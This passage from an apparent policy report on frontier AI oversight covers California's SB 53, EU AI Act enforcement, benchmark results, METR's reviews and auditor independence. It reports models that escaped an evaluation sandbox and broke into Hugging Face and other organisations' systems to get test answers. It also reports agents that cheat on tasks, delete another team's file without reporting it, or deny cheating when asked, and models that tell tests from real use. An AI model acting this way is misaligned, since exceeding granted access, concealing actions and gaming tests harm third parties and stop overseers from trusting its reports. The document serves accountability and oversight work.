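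Scores also go out of date when companies change their promises. Anthropic, which had the highest score in December 2025, released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Gallagher, the new version dropped the company's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some revisions weakened companies' commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires companies to justify material changes, but only changes to the framework that the law covers.

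### Why the law may reward vague promises

Suppose one developer makes ten precise promises and keeps nine, while another makes ten promises to do whatever is "appropriate". The state could penalise the first developer for the broken promise, but would struggle to prove that the second had broken any, even if it did far less for safety. A lawyer trying to reduce a client's legal risk would therefore recommend vague promises.

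Two leading developers have since published legal documents that fit this prediction. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI published its legal framework in May. Both companies' more detailed promises are in voluntary documents.

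Keeping the legal document separate from the Preparedness Framework may have some benefits. OpenAI writes that the framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, and that its definitions differ from the law's. Companies might stop making experimental promises if all of them became legally binding. A separate legal document lets companies keep ambitious voluntary policies, but the public then has to rely on criticism and reputation to enforce them.

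Precise promises create another problem if the company measures its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A company deciding whether its model has long-range autonomy would face the same pressure, especially when no good test for it exists.

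The penalty seems too small to explain the vagueness by itself. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion when she wrote. At that rate, a $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue. Companies may worry more that an official finding would damage their reputation or help someone else sue them.

The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended the law's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical rules but does not want the companies to write them either. She points to financial auditing, in which an independent board sets the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She argues that independent audits alone would not be enough. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed its compliance framework, she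 says, because the framework was designed to be easy to pass.

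## Incident reports and the EU's first information requests in 2026

Besides safety frameworks, which describe what developers intend to do, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to tell the authorities when certain things go wrong. Both reporting duties were tested in their first year, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that models they were evaluating had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

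### The break-ins

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had apparently hacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment without direct internet access. The models got out of this environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

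The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Claude mistook those systems for part of the exercise, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three cases by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. It told the affected organisations on 27 July.

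### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53

SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The table compares the breach with the act's four kinds of critical safety incident.

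| Kind of incident | Did the breach fit? |
| --- | --- |
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), causing death or injury | No, OpenAI reported no such theft and no injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
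| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not, but open to argument |

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, though KQED describes it more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and nobody had asked the models to leave the test environment, so the exclusion may not apply.

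KQED's conclusion is probably still right, but for a different reason. OpenAI's account describes models exploiting technical flaws, not deceiving the company's staff or monitoring systems. Even if a closer investigation found deception, someone would have to decide whether that deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's own description of the breach as "an unprecedented cyber incident" would support a claim that it did.

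Because the rules focus on actual harm, identical safeguard failures can be treated differently. A developer has to report a model's escape if the model shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, but may not have to report the same escape if it does no lasting damage.

The state's first annual incident report, due in 2027, could therefore list no incidents for 2026, even though models from two developers broke into at least four organisations that year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but does not think the work is finished.

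Reporting an incident to the state also does not inform the public. KQED notes that California requires companies to disclose data breaches by hackers, but no equivalent rule requires a developer to disclose that its model hacked someone.

### The EU duty and models still in testing

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident includes death, injury, serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so it covers some events that SB 53 leaves out. A theft of customers' personal data might qualify, for example, but when KQED published its article, it was unclear whether the models had taken any from Hugging Face.

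Both companies told the European Commission about the incidents before announcing them, according to officials quoted in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, 2026). OpenAI did so under the AI Act, according to a report cited in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The EU thus received a report that California's law apparently did not require. The AI Act may not have required it either, since a cautious company might report an incident without being sure that it had to.

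It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and it exempts research. Lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). But people familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

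The text offers some support for the Commission's position. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. The word "development" would add little if nothing that happened during testing could count.

The exemption for research before release fits OpenAI's prototype best, because OpenAI never planned to put it on the market. It fits released models less well, because a company can't easily describe a test of a product it already sells as research before release. OpenAI described only the prototype as "pre-release", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 as well as an internal research model. It is not clear whether each of the named models was on sale when it was tested.

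If the lawyers are right about all testing, the AI Act would not require a developer to report what its most capable models did until it released them. The AI Office would then depend on voluntary reports to learn of the kind of incident that occurred in 2026.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, what share of them the developer detects, and what share of those it reports:

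reports = incidents × share detected × share reported.

Suppose a developer has ten incidents in one year, detects two of them, and reports both. The next year it improves its test environments, which reduces the number of incidents to five, and improves its monitoring, so it detects and reports four of them. A newspaper comparing the two years might conclude that the company had become more dangerous because its reports doubled, even though it had half as many incidents.

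Similarly, Anthropic knew of no break-ins during its tests in June 2026, although at least one had already happened. In July it searched its records and found three. Developers that have not searched their records may still know of none. KQED makes the same point about Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers, none of which had disclosed a similar event when it published its article. By late August, Borak had also mentioned an incident involving a Meta model.

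Anthropic's disclosure is unusually informative because it includes the total number of runs reviewed. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that were affected, which made up the three incidents, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. That is about 4.3 affected runs per 100,000. If the search found only three-quarters of the affected runs, the true number would be eight, or 5.7 per 100,000.

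Even this rate would be hard to compare with another company's, because runs differ in length and difficulty, and a model has more opportunity to escape in a test that lasts days than in one that lasts minutes. OpenAI's disclosure gave no comparable denominator. OpenAI reported that its continuing review had found a few accounts on other services that its models had accessed during other tests, so its count also rose as it kept looking.

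SB 53's deadline makes the problem worse because it starts only when the developer discovers an incident. By never looking for incidents, a developer can avoid legal duties and the creation of evidence that may be used in a lawsuit. A regulator that treated a high number of reported incidents as a sign of bad conduct would give developers another reason not to look.

### OpenAI's proposal to change the law

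In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

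A monitoring duty would address the problem of detection, but a developer could detect a break-in like the one at Hugging Face and still have no duty to report it unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. The state would also need a way to confirm that the monitoring took place, since the evidence would be in the developer's own systems.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could protect OpenAI from competition, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He accepted that the proposed protections might still be needed. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state regulation in 2025, when it wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". It wrote that its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and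 delays to frontier research".

His objection is strongest if the new duties apply to every developer. SB 53 already applies its framework requirement only to large developers, and legislators could limit a monitoring duty in the same way. That limit would protect competition but reduce safety somewhat, because a small company's model could also escape.

### What the AI Office can do

A regulator that can demand information does not have to wait for a company to report an incident. The AI Office's powers increase in stages. The table summarises these stages, drawing on *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, Euractiv, 2026) and the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026).

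| Stage | What the AI Office or Commission can do | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal dialogue | Discuss a provider's practices and receive documents | The provider takes part voluntarily |
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | A provider that ignores a first request can receive another, and risks a fine if it ignores that |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information received is insufficient, or the office's scientific panel has issued an alert |
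| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The provider may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings |

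The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal talks as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office planned to intensify these talks once it had enforcement powers. They may get answers faster than formal demands, but a provider can refuse to discuss any topic.

The Commission can skip stages, and it can demand information or test a model before it opens a formal case. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a provider appears at first sight to have broken the law, it can also order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market.

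The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, needs only a simple majority of its members to issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control and how hard newer models are to monitor, as the European Commission notes on the panel's web page.

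Christoph puts the maximum fine for failing to answer a request at 1% of turnover, but Article 101 sets a 3% limit for false or missing answers, the same as for breaking the Act's other rules. If the limit for false answers were lower, a company that had committed a serious violation might find it cheaper to lie about it than to admit it.

### The requests of August and October

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complex than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

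Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described the questions to Euractiv without naming the companies. On security, the office asked how developers protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen later added that the security questions covered whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

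The office did not send these safety questions to every provider because, Virkkunen explained, it had already been in close contact with some of them. A provider that received no request may therefore have been unusually cooperative, and if the list of recipients became public, it would not show which providers the office suspected of breaking the rules.

Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published a summary of their training content or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Because of this selection, their replies could not be used to estimate how well providers in general comply. The number of published summaries roughly doubled between early August and early December. Both the letters and the start of enforcement may have contributed to the increase.

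By October, the office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

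Both companies have replied. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies, and Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc. Neither the replies nor the Commission's view of them is public. The procedural rules protect business secrets in a formal case, so much of the material may stay confidential even if the Commission imposes a fine.

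### How the AI Office could test an answer

A company must answer an information request, but the office still has to check whether the answer is true. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups warn that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, among other things.

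The right check depends on the question, so the table lists a suggested check for each subject the office is known to have asked about, except copyright.

| Subject of the question | A possible check |
| --- | --- |
| Protection against theft | Have independent experts examine the infrastructure that hosts the model |
| Access for outside evaluators | Put the same question to the evaluators and compare the answers |
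| Monitoring after release | Use test accounts to do things the company says it would notice |
| Number of incidents | Compare the answer with reports from affected organisations, then repeat the company's search |

Researchers found omissions in replies to subject access requests by comparing the replies with data they had already seen an app collect. The AI Office could do the same with incidents. Suppose the office learns of five break-ins from the affected organisations before writing to a developer, and the developer's reply lists four of them. The developer has then disclosed 80% of the cases the office could check, and its reported total is probably too low. This check works only if the developer does not know which cases the office has on file, and it misses any break-in that neither the developer nor the affected organisation noticed.

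Checking a random sample of the developer's records is likely to miss rare events. Suppose Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs had missed another six affected runs. An inspector who examined 1,000 runs at random would have about a 4% chance of finding at least one of them. For a 50% chance, the inspector would need to examine more than 15,000.

It would be better for the office to test the search itself by inserting records of 20 staged escapes among the real ones and having the company search again. If the company found 18, its recall would be roughly 90% for escapes of that type, but it might be lower for types nobody had thought to stage. The office would also have to check that the company had kept and handed over all its records.

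The office can check claims about a model's abilities by testing the model directly. The implementing regulation lets the Commission demand the same access that the company's own employees have, including to the weights and source code. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers do. This makes it harder for the company to prepare the model for the test. A website could prepare for a test in a similar way, by showing a more compliant page to a crawler it recognises. But when the office tests a company's monitoring, it would have to leave the logging on, since the monitoring may depend on the logs.

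To check a company's past conduct, the office needs records and witnesses, because testing a model today can't show whether the company ran a promised test in March. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Mätzler adds that the Commission has a separate reporting channel for companies that build products on others' models. An employee who took part in a test, or knows that nobody ran it, could contradict a written answer that looks complete.

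This work takes skilled staff. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the office had about 140 employees earlier in 2026, of whom around 40 worked on AI safety. McNeil reports that it was adding 38 people in July. Christoph cites the civil-society group Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. With fewer people, the office may have to accept most of the answers it receives and check only a few closely, so companies should not be able to predict which answers it will check.

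A false answer can also have consequences for a company years later. The Commission can reopen a case closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each new information request restarts that period, up to a usual maximum of ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If an employee left a developer in 2029 and revealed that an answer from 2026 was misleading, the Commission could therefore still have time to act.

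## Outside tests of released models and inside reviews of developers

The AI Office can demand a developer's records and test its models. Outsiders lack those powers, but they can check more than a developer's documents by testing its released models or asking the company to let them review it from the inside.

### The same tests for every model

The nearest equivalent of a cookie crawl is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The company runs its own safety tests on new models and publishes the results. The tracker covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks, though Gray Swan has not run every benchmark on every model.

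*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

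Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models. The table shows eight of them, with figures from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
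| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios, although that choice might explain the gap between 0.8% and 1.1%. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so one model's score is weak evidence of its developer's general practices.

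Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it does not show in which scenarios the model cheated. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. If that one scenario involved switching off a monitoring system, the model might be more dangerous than one that often takes shortcuts with files.

As with cookie notices, the result also depends on what researchers count. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. Counting models that cheated at least once can give a much higher figure than counting runs with cheating, because a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about a 98% chance of cheating at least once in 500 runs. Most of the five models also would not admit to cheating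 when the testers asked, so testers have to examine what a model did rather than rely on its own account.

Other benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards resist attempts to trick it into helping with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts against Astra or about 12 against Neon. Real attackers learn from their failures and might need fewer, but the developer might notice the attempts and ban the account.

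### Why a score does not settle a legal question

No law limits how often a model may cheat. Under SB 53, Grok 4.7's score of 50.9% would matter directly if xAI's safety framework set a limit on this kind of behaviour, as an earlier version of the framework did for lying. In the EU, a poor score could be evidence that a provider had not mitigated a systemic risk, as Article 55 of the AI Act requires. Someone would still have to decide whether this kind of cheating is a systemic risk and how much mitigation is enough.

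A good score does not prove compliance either. OpenAI could have skipped every test it promised to run on GPT-6.2 Astra and still released a model that seldom cheats.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so developers cannot train models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy as measurements but less useful as evidence of a violation, because neither the developer nor anyone else can examine the cases behind a bad result. A regulator that relied on such a test would probably have to show the items to the developer in confidence and then replace them.

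Outsiders can also test only what a company releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. A developer may use such a model in its own research for months, with different safeguards from those on its public products. Gray Swan cannot test such a model, although some of the worst risks, such as a model sabotaging the company's own safety work, arise from internal use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even tests of released models may miss dangerous behaviour.

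Outside tests suit some other duties much better. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. A researcher could generate 1,000 images with each of 100 products and check every file for a mark. This would resemble a cookie crawl, because there are many such products and each check has a yes-or-no answer.

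It would also have some of the same errors. Some watermarks are detectable only with the developer's software, so a researcher without it could mistake a marked image for an unmarked one. The law also requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a mark that disappears when someone crops the image has a weakness that may or may not be a violation.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report

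METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several documents in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess the part of the August report about the danger that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe.

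METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes material that the public version leaves out. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions.

Anthropic bases its case on eight claims. It argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers more plausible.

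METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk as of July 2026. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

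These judgements are compatible. A rough way to see why is to split the risk into three parts:

risk = chance that the model is capable enough × chance that such a model is dangerously misaligned × chance that safeguards then fail.

Suppose a reviewer puts the first chance at 1%. The risk is then at most 1%, even if the reviewer knows nothing about the other two. If a later model raises the first chance to 50%, the limit rises to 50%, and the reviewer needs good evidence about misalignment and safeguards to lower it. The numbers are invented, but METR reasons this way, so its agreement about the July models gives little reassurance about more capable ones.

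The doubt about detection is more serious. If Anthropic's methods would have found low risk even when the risk was high, their result is weak evidence that the risk is low, even if the company applied them honestly.

### What the public version left out

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider with only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to discover the mistake.

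A second case concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described the increase as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement may well have been accurate, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two.

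That difference matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic gave METR the private report and extensive non-public data for the review.

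METR had reviewed the same topic in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It also relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer, which could matter because the survey was small.

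| METR's review | Material from Anthropic | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Some non-public material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report only | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited abilities |
| Automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive non-public data | Risk low, but an early warning threshold may have been crossed |

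In all three reviews, METR accepted the company's conclusion about risk but disagreed with the company about something else, and readers of the public report would want to know about that disagreement. A summary that recorded only whether the reviewer agreed with the company would omit most of this information.

In early 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, no redacted information was important to the reviewers' conclusions. Without such a statement, readers have to guess whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a problem.

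Because a company with a veto can stop a review from appearing, the published reviews may also be a favourable selection, as the published bias audits in New York probably were. Anthropic let a critical review appear without redactions, which is some evidence that it was not using its veto to hide criticism. But outsiders cannot calculate how often companies block reviews unless someone discloses the blocked ones. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether they affected the findings.

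None of these reviews checked legal compliance. METR assessed whether Anthropic's arguments about risk were sound, not whether the company had followed the framework that SB 53 requires.

### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more systematic version of such reviews. Outside experts would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. They would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the relevant laws and good industry practice. Such an audit would cover conduct directly and include models the company uses only internally.

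The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company.

| Level | What the auditor sees and takes on trust | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
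| AAL-2 | Has more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines the company's systems and internal processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Has enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

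Depending on the level and subject of the audit, an auditor might need access to the inside of a model, details of its training, records of how the company allocates its computing power, minutes of decisions, and staff. The computing records could reveal, for example, a training run the company had not mentioned. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The researchers also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to hand over, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

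METR's October review would rank low on this scale, because the reviewers relied on one document written by the company. The November review came closer to AAL-2, at least on automated research. Neither review could have ruled out deliberate deception. According to the proposal, nobody can yet do an AAL-4 audit, so a developer that kept false records might pass any audit available today.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and they want the conclusion to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They also want new reviews after events such as a major release or a serious incident. Anthropic's August report covers models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the report's misalignment section three months later. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. With an annual audit, customers would have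 been relying on findings about models the company had already replaced.

Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles to auditing well, but their employers could gain work and influence if it became standard.

### Auditors who depend on the company

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there, run with the state's environmental regulator. Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit,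 though true emissions were typically higher.

For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories responded by reducing their pollution.

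The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it is unclear whether the payments, the random assignment or the repeat measurements mattered most. Its lessons may also carry over imperfectly to AI audits. A technician can check a pollution reading by measuring the chimney's smoke again, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is misaligned, which would make a biased audit harder to detect. There are also so few frontier developers and qualified auditors that random assignment would often send the same people back to the same company.

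AI evaluators already have financial ties to developers, even when they do not charge for their work. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the non-profit received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees. The donations had no conditions, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. Still, more than a third of its revenue came from people whose wealth may rise or fall with the companies it evaluates.

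Staff also move between evaluators and developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises its checklist for covering employment by the developer during the evaluation but not recent employment or job offers. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Another METR researcher had left OpenAI before contributing to a report that covered the company.

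Scientific journals have stricter rules. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. US heart associations also count ties to a competitor of the company whose product is under review, and they bar panel members with such ties from voting on the relevant recommendations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in them, but Bak-Coleman points out that the standard does not expressly forbid such a competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI chose the company Goodfire as an assessor. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire the year before.

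These cases show that evaluators have conflicts of interest, but not that any evaluator changed a finding because of one. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's reports is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that such evaluators avoid criticising developers. Very strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they have worked for the companies that build them. A ban on evaluating a recent employer seems a reasonable compromise, since it would leave them free to evaluate other developers. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

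Payment reforms would not remove the company's control over access. The company might not invite back an evaluator who publishes a harsh report, and smaller organisations may depend on such invitations to stay relevant. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) discusses an open letter in which the forum sets out conditions for "embedded evaluators", who would work inside AI companies, and compares the idea to the resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants. But those inspectors work for the government, and a plant's owner cannot ask them to leave because they found a fault, a protection that evaluators admitted under a contract lack.

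Financial auditing offers a partial remedy. After accounting scandals such as Enron's, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them, although companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The threat of losing accreditation would discourage auditors from being too lenient only if this body repeated some of their checks, as the New York State Comptroller did with New York City's review of bias audits.

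### What employees can add

Employees may know things that a company does not put in a report or show to an auditor. An engineer may know that the company tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released, or that a manager softened a conclusion before it reached the board. Employees can also tell an investigator where to look. A random check of test records would probably miss a rare break-in, but an employee who remembered one could give its date.

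In other industries, employees have exposed many violations that auditors missed. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the main financial regulator. The study could include only discovered frauds, so it does not show what share of all frauds employees reveal.

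Whistleblowers often face retaliation. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. A right to sue helps only after the retaliation has happened, so confidential channels like the European Commission's matter. These channels may protect people less at an AI developer, where perhaps five people know the details of a particular safety test and the company could easily guess who had talked.

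SB 53's new whistleblower protection also leaves out many potential witnesses because it covers only certain safety staff. An engineer who maintains servers might discover that a promised monitoring system was switched off for a month, but would have to rely on California's general law protecting employees who report illegal conduct. That law may help more than it used to, since failing to follow a published framework can now be illegal.

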